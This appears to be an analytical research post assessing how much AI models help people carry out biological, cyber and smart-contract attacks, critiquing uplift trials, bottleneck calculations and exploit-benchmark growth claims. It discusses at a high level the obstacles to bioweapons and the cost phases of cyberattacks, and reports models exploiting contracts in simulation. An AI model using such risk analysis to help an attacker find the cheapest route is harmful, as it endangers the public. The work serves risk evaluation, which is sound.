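Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task, which takes about three days, was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The risk ratio is 3, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The published total for the internet group after a second attempt is three successes, but the counts show only two.

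Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials of this kind should aim for detailed observation and give up on statistical significance, because people differ so much and success is hard to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for statistical significance instead. Both approaches are useful, but only trials with large groups can check a claim that AI helps by a particular factor. In the Los Alamos pilot, the baseline success rate was one in five, so the pilot could have shown at most a fivefold increase, even if everyone with AI had succeeded. Its observations did show how the models failed. In an earlier version of the pilot, a ChatGPT model with video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

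The UK AI Security Institute says its internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model. It gives no success rate for people without one. Five of the 76 people in the Active Site trial's internet group also succeeded at hard tasks, so success with AI does not by itself show that the AI helped. The institute also says that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or more determined people may have both used it more and worked harder.

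The institute commissioned a trial on computer intrusion from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. All 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, and a randomly chosen half had access to AI models from 2025. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the effects on completion were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical backgrounds. The novices gained most on the opening questions, so AI may mainly have helped them get started. Refusals by the AI models also slowed down half of the participants who used them.

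| Trial | Participants | Models | Task | Baseline | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet only, 6.6% completed the core tasks | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | OpenAI's o1 | Laboratory work over three days | Internet only, 1 of 5 on the first attempt | 3 of 5 on the first attempt |
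| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Computer-based biology | Internet only, about 5% accuracy | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Novices | Leading models up to 2025 | Written laboratory protocols | Internet only | Odds ratio 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Anthropic's trials | Experts | Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 | Written laboratory protocols | Experts without the model | 1.82 and 1.97 times the score |
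| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Unreleased model tested by Amazon | Written plans in four domains | Internet search | Material gain in one domain, not biology |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, novice and technical | Leading models of 2025 | Simulated computer intrusion | No AI | Mostly not significant |

### Why the laboratory gain was so small

The novices in the Active Site trial and the novices Zhang and colleagues tested used many of the same models, so the age of the models can't explain why AI helped so much more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory.

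Low statistical power explains part of the difference. Power is the chance that a trial will find a significant effect if a real one exists. The Active Site team had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had also expected more successes than there were. At the actual baseline, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it was quite likely to miss a modest benefit. But low power can't explain the gap between the trial's result and a fivefold gain like the one on the virology test, because the trial's interval ends at 2.62.

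Weak prompting may partly explain the result. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. METR suggests that many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, so such trials may underestimate what a practised user could do. But heavier users did not clearly do better at growing cells. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

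The evidence is firmer that wrong answers held people back. When participants asked which materials they needed to assemble DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and products. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Novices working at a computer also had trouble judging answers. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

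Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models did better, because the models were usually more reliable than the novices on those tests. In the DNA task, however, deferring meant ordering the wrong materials, so more trust in the model would not have solved the problem. An expert can often tell when deferring will help, but a novice has no good way to know.

Manual skill was a real obstacle in this trial, and a chatbot can't practise on the user's behalf, but the models' mistakes in planning mattered at least as much. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to show than to describe. However, manual skill doesn't explain the differences between tasks well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seems to have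 helped most there. Assembling DNA involves more planning on a computer, and the AI group did slightly worse at it.

Eight weeks may also have been too short. The AI group was ahead at almost every intermediate step, and with more time it could have turned some of that lead into completed tasks. But more time would also have helped the internet group. As both success rates approach 100%, the risk ratio approaches 1, and the benefit of AI shows up as time saved. The cell-growing task already shows some of this pattern, since its risk ratio was only 1.25 but AI saved about six days.

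The trial also left out some stages where AI could help or hinder. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials from outside, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, or as evidence that their successful participants could have completed a whole project alone.

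### Newer models

The models in the Active Site trial were over a year old by late 2026, and their successors score much higher on biology tests. How much this matters depends on which tasks people failed. A newer model that made fewer sequence errors would have helped directly with assembling DNA. But only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, even though the researchers supplied the DNA for that task. If a better model had made DNA assembly certain and changed nothing else, at most 18% would have completed the core tasks, less than three times the internet group's rate. For a tenfold gain, many more people in the AI group would also have had to produce the virus.

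Better models could give novices a large gain in the laboratory, for instance by spotting mistakes in photographs or guiding them step by step as they work. The 2025 trial can't rule this out, and citing it as evidence about current models is extrapolation. Inferring a large laboratory gain from newer benchmark scores is also extrapolation, because the 2025 models gave novices little measurable help even though they had already beaten most experts on the virology test.

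The age of the models is a much stronger objection to the intrusion trial. In 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview sometimes carried out a simulated attack alone, and a model that can do that no longer requires a capable user. The small gains that Aguirre and colleagues found with 2025 models are therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do with the newer models if their safeguards failed.

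As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site says it plans to repeat its trial as models improve.

### Experts and people with some training

Filippa Lentzos is concerned about organisations that already have trained scientists, which suggests that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask and can recognise bad advice, so they could benefit from a new model long before novices do. If so, a company that waited for novices to succeed would get its warning too late. But there are far more novices, so even a small increase in their success rate could matter more in total.

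Comparing risk ratios can't show which group is more dangerous, because a true claim of a tenfold gain can be about the less dangerous one. Suppose AI raises an expert's chance of success from 30% to 60% and a novice's from 0.1% to 1%. The novice's risk ratio is 10 and the expert's is 2, but AI adds 30 percentage points for the expert and only 0.9 for the novice. For AI to add the same number of successes in both groups, about 33 times as many novices as experts would have to attempt the task.

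There is little evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In the intrusion trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, though the difference was uncertain. Anthropic's trials found that experts wrote better protocols with AI, but they didn't test laboratory work. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. Experts also differ widely in experience, which makes small groups hard to compare. To avoid this, a trial could give each expert two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare each expert's two results.

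### Cost and timing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year, according to an account METR published in February 2026. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a laboratory trial costs about as much as a good benchmark. METR considers a shortage of people able to run such trials a bigger obstacle than money.

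A larger trial would be needed to settle whether AI gives a modest benefit. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, then by a standard calculation a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, which is more than four times the size of the Active Site trial. Somewhat easier tasks would also help, because more people would succeed and the same number of participants would give a more precise result.

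Trial results also arrive late. Active Site published its results six months after the last session, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a formula fitted to past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. The idea is sensible, but there are too few laboratory trials to fit such a formula, and one fitted to computer-based trials would probably have predicted a much larger effect than Active Site found.

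METR proposes running trials about every six months, testing several models at once, and using benchmarks between trials. This works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

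## Finding the steps that AI does not make cheaper

In the Active Site trial, AI seemed to help novices grow cells but not assemble DNA, and a project that needs both can fail at either one. A claim about a whole task therefore depends on its bottlenecks, the steps that AI does little to make cheaper or more likely to succeed. These steps can keep the total cost high or the chance of success low. Cost and success need separate calculations, which can produce very different results for the same AI system.

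### How much of the cost AI affects

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of a task's cost *k* times cheaper and leaves the rest alone. If the task used to cost 1, it now costs (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so the whole task becomes cheaper by this factor:

$$\text{times cheaper} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

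| Share of the cost that AI affects | Total, if that share is 10 times cheaper | Total, if 100 times cheaper | Total, if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times cheaper | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI affects 60% of the cost, making that part free saves little more than making it ten times cheaper, so two forecasters could disagree about *k* by an order of magnitude and still get nearly the same total. The last column is an upper limit. A claim that a task will become ten times cheaper implies that AI will affect at least 90% of its cost, and a hundredfold claim implies at least 99%. A single unaffected step that makes up more than a tenth of the cost refutes the tenfold claim.

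That refutation holds only for one way of doing the task. Suppose an attacker's usual method costs $100,000, and AI makes 60% of that work a hundred times cheaper. Another method costs $300,000, so nobody uses it, but AI can make all of it a hundred times cheaper. With AI, the usual method costs $40,600 and the other costs $3,000. The attacker switches, and the task becomes about 33 times cheaper, rather than the 2.5 times that the formula gave for the usual method. A forecaster who studies only how people do the task today can miss this switch.

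### Chains of steps

The cost of a task is the sum of the costs of its steps, but if the steps are independent and must all work in the same attempt, the chance of success is the product of their individual chances. If a task has five such steps that each work half the time, an attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. Making one step certain to work doubles that to 6%. Raising all five steps to 80% gives 33%, more than ten times the original rate.

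Raising every step from 50% to 60% gives an overall success rate of 7.8%, which is better than perfecting one step. Small gains at every step can therefore matter more than a large gain at one, and they are harder to detect. With groups the size of Active Site's, a trial would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at any one step.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. But the same people often do every step, so a group that succeeds at one is more likely to succeed at the others. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages for five steps gives a 3% chance of completing them all. In fact, about 30% of the groups' attempts would succeed. If AI made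 every group as skilled as the best, multiplying the averages would predict a 19-fold gain in success, but the true gain would be twofold. In this example, assuming the steps are independent understates the existing danger and exaggerates what AI adds.

The steps also aren't independent when detection at one step ends the attempt and puts defenders on guard against the next attempt. If people can see that a step failed and repeat it, as in the earlier example with virology problems, raising the success rate of all five steps to 80% cuts the number of tries by only a factor of 1.6.

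### The phases of a cyberattack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind framework for identifying which parts of a cyberattack AI could make cheaper. The researchers started with more than 12,000 catalogued attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They used these and other incident records to choose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They also divided attacks into seven phases, following a scheme that defenders already used.

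Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as phases that take at least a tenth of an attack's total resources, whether or not AI can help with them. Ten security experts at Google estimated what 13 major attacks since 2010 would cost to repeat, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers converted the working time into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

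The table below lists the phases from most to least expensive. The shares are their averages, and the last column applies the share-of-cost formula to them.

| Phase | Average share of the cost | Times cheaper in total, if this phase and all those above it become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software | 36% | 1.5 |
| Researching the target | 19% | 2.2 |
| Final theft, spying or damage | 18% | 3.5 |
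| Using a flaw to break in | 10% | 5.4 |
| Getting the software to the target | 8% | 9.6 |
| Controlling it from outside | 6% | 24 |
| Installing it for lasting access | 3% | 100 |

Even if AI made the five most expensive phases a hundred times cheaper, the whole attack would become slightly less than ten times cheaper. The other two phases account for less than a tenth of the original cost, but they would make up most of the new cost.

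The shares are rough because no more than two experts estimated the costs of each attack, and because one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raised the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The shares also depend on the attacker. A novice would have to add the cost of training, and a gang that reuses the same software against many victims pays for it once but has to research every target.

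Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

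They also found that existing tests neglected evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence (keeping access to a system). Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) say in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that AI could be particularly effective at both. Rodriguez and colleagues place them mainly in the last two phases of the table. By the share-of-cost formula, making those two phases free would make an attack only 1.1 times cheaper. But defenders can stop an attacker they detect early, so better hiding could make the whole attack more likely to succeed. The cost shares don't capture this effect.

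The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly advises companies to look for the stages of an attack where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. Google continued to use this approach in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Experts estimated the cost of each phase of past attacks, and Google estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

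### What has changed since 2025

By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if a single attempt succeeded. A solved challenge could still need many paid attempts for each success, so the increase from six to 11 doesn't show that the cost fell.

Google had also commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulated whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. If each attack had five independent stages and the model passed each stage half the time, the chance of it failing every challenge would be under 2%, even with only ten attempts at each. So the model was probably either much weaker at some stages than its single-skill scores suggested, or stuck at the same point on every attempt.

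The obstacle did not last long. In 2026, models from two other developers completed a different simulated network attack without help. In October, Google wrote in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it could not rule out that its new model, without safeguards, was approaching the company's threshold for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks. The passage, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, contains a similar warning about biological information.

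Simulations may still leave out the real bottleneck. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. But he thinks testers are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. If he is right, near-perfect scores on isolated skills are weak evidence that no expensive steps remain.

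### What Aum Shinrikyo could not buy

Biology has no comparable published table of costs by phase, so much of the evidence about its bottlenecks comes from history. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack, also had a biological weapons programme, which Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes as the most extensive discovered outside a state. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology. The cult repeatedly attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, but apparently none harmed anyone.

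Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from interviews with cult members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 study by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, calls the failure "over determined". The cult probably never had a dangerous agent. If it had obtained one, it would probably have struggled to produce it. Members would then almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and the cult's methods of spreading the agent were poor.

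As an invented example, suppose a group has a 10% chance of getting past each of four such obstacles, independently, so it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If AI removed one obstacle completely, the group would be ten times as likely to succeed. A claim that AI increased its chance of success by "an order of magnitude" would be true, but the group would still fail 999 times in 1,000. If AI instead raised the chance at each obstacle to 50%, the group would succeed once in 16 attempts, 625 times as often as without AI. Aum's record is therefore reassuring about an AI model that helps with one obstacle, but much less reassuring about one that helps moderately with all of them.

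The cult had money but was badly managed. It moved to mass production with no evidence that it had anything harmful. After police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, it expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Bleek thinks this mismanagement contributed about as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty of the work, and that later groups may be more competent. A present-day AI model could have pointed out some of the elementary mistakes, but the cult might not have listened, since it also pursued plasma guns and giant mirrors in space as weapons.

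The same organisation did make sarin, a chemical weapon, under the same leader and with the same motive and source of money, which makes the two programmes useful to compare. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that biological work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas appropriately trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe. However, the head of the biological programme had trained with viruses and lacked practice with bacteria, so some of the difference may be due to who happened to join the cult.

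### Tacit knowledge in organisations

The "hands-on feel" is a form of tacit knowledge, and two scholars of weapons programmes argue that organisations have it as well as individuals. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares state and terrorist programmes and argues that money and scientists were not enough. Results also depended on whether managers kept teams together and let them share what they had learned, which secrecy made harder. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) argues that threat assessments focus too much on materials and technology and too little on the people and working relationships that make them usable.

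On this account, hiding hinders a group in ways that its budget doesn't show, because it can't recruit openly or ask other laboratories for advice. AI could remove part of this difficulty. When an experiment fails, a scientist with no experienced colleague to ask can ask a chatbot instead. But the chatbot's advice depends on what the user notices and reports.

Google reports that outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro could save technically trained users time on chemical and biological tasks, but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less training. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect organised groups to gain more practical ability from the same information than lone individuals do, because groups can pool skills and equipment. A single bottleneck estimate for "a bad actor" would hide that difference.

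### The fall in DNA prices as a precedent

One of biology's inputs has already become much cheaper. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome (reading its DNA) cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. That is a fall of 5.3 orders of magnitude in 21 years, or 0.25 a year. Roughly three of those orders of magnitude came between 2007 and 2011, when the cost dropped from about $10 million to about $10,000. Extending the trend from those four years would have given a forecast of a $10 genome by 2015, when the actual cost was still above $1,000.

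The price of making DNA to order (synthesis) fell more slowly. Rob Carlson, an analyst who has long tracked these prices, published figures showing that it fell from several dollars per letter around 2000 to roughly ten cents by the late 2010s, a little under two orders of magnitude.

These are prices for one input. The institute's sequencing figure leaves out most of the work of interpreting the data. Transformer reports that in 2017 scientists built a synthetic horsepox virus, which is harmless to humans, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. If staff and laboratory costs added $400,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, then cutting the price of the DNA a hundredfold would make the whole project only about 1.25 times cheaper.

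The precedent shows that an input to biological work can become thousands of times cheaper within a few years, so a sceptic can't dismiss a forecast of a tenfold fall just because it sounds extreme. It also shows that such a fall need not lead to many attacks. According to Transformer, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

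But the absence of a worse attack is weak evidence, because such attacks were already rare. If one came every 50 years on average and cheap DNA tripled the rate, there would still be about a 30% chance of no attack in 20 years. Cheap DNA also doesn't tell a novice what to try next or why an experiment failed, as people fear AI will, so it didn't help with some of the steps that AI might make easier. Synthesis companies can also screen their orders, and Chan and colleagues describe synthesis as a critical control point between a digital design and a physical molecule. Open-weight models have no such control point.

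Protein structures are a closer precedent because AI itself caused the fall in cost. Before 2020, working out the structure of one protein could take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the free public database but could make little of the results, because the bottleneck had become knowing how to use the information.

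### Whether the bottlenecks will last

People who expect AI to cause large cost reductions reply that AI can also ease the remaining bottlenecks. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, the skill that novices were supposed to lack. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that supports the SecureBio scientists' view of tacit knowledge and reports that current models can guide a user accurately through difficult virus work. The laboratory trials with novices have not yet shown a large benefit from AI, but they used older models.

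Robots could remove more of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI models direct a two-armed robot. The system wrote its own protocols, detected procedural errors and grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In three laboratory checks for ABC-Bench, a robot running code written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA correctly. Growing cells and assembling DNA were two of the three core tasks in the Active Site trial.

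These systems worked in research laboratories, where trained people had installed the equipment and could supply and repair it. Somebody without such a laboratory would need less skill with automation, but would need money and access to the equipment instead. An organisation can get these more easily than a lone individual, though the owner of a rented laboratory can still refuse a customer.

Once AI has made the other steps of a task much cheaper, even partial progress on a bottleneck can greatly reduce the total cost. If AI makes the steps behind 90% of a task's cost a hundred times cheaper, the total falls 9.2-fold, and the untouched steps make up 92% of what remains. Halving the cost of those untouched steps would raise the total reduction to 17-fold, while making the other steps another ten times cheaper would raise it only to 9.9-fold. Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure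 planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately for each type of user. This could reveal early progress on a bottleneck, which a single overall score would probably hide.

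## A worked check: the claim that AI theft capability doubles every 1.3 months

Anthropic's smart-contract study of December 2025 is a good case for trying the whole procedure because it has fewer hidden steps than almost any other test of a dangerous skill, and the researchers published some of their costs. A reader could easily shorten its headline result, that the amount stolen in simulation doubled every 1.3 months, to "AI's capability to steal doubles every 1.3 months".

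### What the researchers counted

Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. They left out thefts that depended on deceiving people or on stolen keys, which their AI agents could not attempt. A model had up to 60 minutes to find a contract's flaw and write a program that took money from a simulated copy of the blockchain. It had eight tries at each contract, and the researchers kept the best attempt.

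Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. Models may have read about the older thefts during training, so the trend line uses only thefts from after March 2025 for most models and after June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these later contracts, for at most $4.6 million. CyberInsider reports that there were 34 later contracts, and 19 out of 34 matches the 55.88% success rate that Xiao and colleagues report.

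According to the study, models a year earlier could exploit 2% of the later cases, for $5,000. One contract out of 34 is 2.9%, so the 2% was either rounded down or comes from a different count. Either way, the year's growth is measured from roughly one small theft.

Figures for single models also need checking. Xiao and colleagues credit Opus 4.5 with exploiting 13 of 20 contracts for $3.7 million, while CryptoRank credits it with 17 contracts and $4.5 million. The larger figures probably include thefts from before June 2025, which could have been in the model's training data.

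### Six hundredfold and twelvefold

The increase from $5,000 to $4.6 million is 920-fold. This is somewhat more than the 600-fold yearly increase the doubling time implies, because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the first and last points.

The study's token counts imply a much lower rate. The median number of tokens used in a successful theft fell by 70.2% across four generations of Claude models, released over slightly less than six months. That drop produced the 3.4-fold gain in successes for the same computing budget, which would become a gain of about 12-fold over a full year at the same pace.

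Even the 12-fold figure is at the high end of what the study supports. A chart caption gives the fall as 65.8%, which works out at about 8.5-fold a year. The conclusion gives a further fall of 22% every two months, which is 4.4-fold a year. Xiao and colleagues don't reconcile the three figures.

The 12 is the better starting point for estimating how much cheaper this kind of theft has become, because it measures effort, while the 600 measures revenue. Even the 12 seems to leave out the tokens spent on failed attempts.

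| What grew | Growth in a year | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated takings, fitted line | 600-fold | 2.8 |
| Simulated takings, first figure to last | 920-fold | 3.0 |
| The same, without the two richest contracts | 74-fold | 1.9 |
| Share of later contracts robbed | 19-fold to 28-fold | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Successful thefts per token | 4-fold to 12-fold | 0.6 to 1.1 |

### Two contracts out of nineteen

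Two of the 19 contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 yielded about $370,000, averaging about $22,000 each. Without those two, and assuming the earlier $5,000 came from neither of them, the total would have grown 74-fold in the year, doubling about every two months.

The $4.6 million total also depends heavily on how thoroughly one model exploited one contract. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from FPC, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by going after many more of the places where the same flaw appeared. If Opus 4.5 had stopped where GPT-5 did, the total would have been about $2.2 million, or one doubling less.

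Xiao and colleagues know that a few cases dominate, but they count dollars anyway because a thief cares about money, not about how many flaws a model can exploit. A plain success rate would also treat the two FPC thefts as equal, although one brought in three times as much as the other. These are fair reasons to report dollars, but weaker reasons to treat growth in dollars as growth in skill, because the study found almost no relation between the complexity of a contract's code and the money lost. The loss depended on how much the contract held on the day. A slightly better model that happens to exploit a contract holding a lot of money will therefore appear to have improved far more than it has.

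The error band on the published chart doesn't account for this problem. Xiao and colleagues computed it by repeatedly resampling the models, so it shows how much the slope depends on which models they tested. They did not resample the contracts, and doing that too would almost certainly have made the band wider.

### Where the growth has to stop

With 19 of 34 contracts already robbed, the success rate can rise by a factor of 1.8 at most. At one doubling every 1.3 months, that is less than five weeks of growth. Any further increase has to come from taking more money per contract, which is limited by what the contracts and the markets around them hold.

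That second limit could be some way off. The benchmark includes 48 contracts robbed since January 2025, one of which lost $9.6 million and another $104 million. Adding a $104 million theft to a total of $4.6 million would multiply the total by 24, as much as six months of the trend would. Because that increase would come from one contract, it wouldn't be evidence of six months of progress.

Growth this fast can't continue for long. Another year of 600-fold growth would turn $4.6 million into about $2.8 billion, which is more than the $2.72 billion taken in all recorded cryptocurrency thefts in 2025, by one count cited in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026). A second year would bring the figure to $1.7 trillion. This is a reason not to extrapolate the result carelessly, but it doesn't show that the result itself is wrong.

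### Contracts nobody had robbed yet

Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so the results leave out the cost of searching contracts that have no flaw to find. Xiao and colleagues say the benchmark therefore can't show an attacker's profit. They ran a second test much closer to a real thief's situation.

The researchers began with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept only recently traded tokens with public code and at least $1,000 available in the market, which left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each had one attempt at every contract, again in simulation. Each model found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

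Running GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It succeeded on two, so each theft cost $1,738. The thefts brought in $1,847 each on average, for a profit of $109 each, a return of about 6%.

The models succeeded on 0.07% of the 2,849 contracts, against 56% of the contracts that thieves had already robbed. Most of the 2,849 probably had nothing worth stealing, so the 800-fold gap doesn't mean that the models were 800 times worse at this task. It does show how much of the cost of theft lies in searching, which the benchmark leaves out.

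With only two successes, the cost per success is very uncertain. The same search on similar contracts could plausibly have found anywhere from zero to seven flaws, and the 95% interval for the cost of each runs from about $480 to $14,000. The search would be profitable at the low end of that range and lose money at the high end. These costs also exclude the researchers' time and whatever a real thief would spend on moving the money and staying hidden.

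The money an exploit could take depended on timing as well as skill. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 when the models found it but would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the token's market was larger. A real attacker independently exploited the other flaw four days after the models found it and took about $1,000.

Thin margins make profit very sensitive to cost. If the whole bill fell 12-fold in a year and everything else stayed the same, the cost per theft would drop to about $145 and the profit would rise from $109 to about $1,700, a 16-fold increase. A second 12-fold fall would add only about $130 more, because the thief would already be keeping nearly all of the $1,847. Profit growth could therefore slow sharply from one year to the next even if costs kept falling at the same rate.

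It is less clear whether cheaper tokens alone would help with the search. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested models on 541 past attacks and found that most scored between 31% and 38% at detecting flaws, whether they cost five cents a case or $1.77. Better reasoning seems to matter more than a bigger budget. Unfamiliar cases also hurt detection more than exploitation. On attacks that happened after its training data ended, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%, while its exploitation score fell from 44.9% to 38.8%.

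EVMBench, a benchmark that OpenAI and two partners from the cryptocurrency industry released in February 2026, gave similar results. The best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset, and the benchmark's makers concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that the detection results were unstable and warned that code from auditing contests may differ from the code agents encounter in practice, where nobody has labelled the flaws in advance.

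### The 2026 repeat

In May 2026 Anthropic ran an updated version of the test, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). It used 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of every model tested. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

Cheng and colleagues report that takings have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. At that rate, they would grow 145,000-fold in a year. The paper remarks that the plateau Xiao and colleagues expected has evidently not arrived. On its face, the repeat shows faster growth than the original trend.

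The 0.7 is much less impressive than the 12 out of 12. The new slope covers less than six months and only a handful of models, all Anthropic's own. With 12 contracts, one or two can decide the ranking. Only Mythos Preview exploited Makina, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited Truebit. The $35 million also doesn't belong on the same trend line as the earlier $4.6 million, because the contracts are different and may have held more money. The test is now saturated, so later models can take more money from the same 12 contracts but can't increase the number exploited.

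Cheng and colleagues also give the earlier doubling time as 1.1 months, while the December study gives 1.3. Their chart covers only Anthropic's models and the earlier chart included GPT-5, which may explain the difference. Doubling every 1.1 months means about 1,900-fold growth in a year, compared with about 600-fold for every 1.3 months.

So the repeat is good evidence that models kept getting better at this task and that the best one can now exploit most flaws of the kind human thieves find, but it's poor evidence for any particular rate of improvement.

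### What thieves actually took

If real thefts through contract flaws had grown at the simulated rate, losses in 2026 would have been hundreds of times those in 2025. Several security firms track these losses, and none of their counts shows an increase close to that.

| Source | What it covers | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | All cryptocurrency hacks, first half of the year | 83 hacks, $2.3 billion (2025) | 207 hacks, $972 million (2026) |
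| Frances | All cryptocurrency hacks, January to October | 120 hacks, $2.51 billion (2025) | 325 hacks, $8.74 billion, or $2.38 billion without Binance (2026) |
| CertiK | Losses from code flaws over six months | $350 million (April to September 2025) | $152 million (January to June 2026) |
| Hacken | Losses from contract flaws, per quarter | About $120 million (first three quarters of 2025) | About $84 million (second quarter of 2026) |

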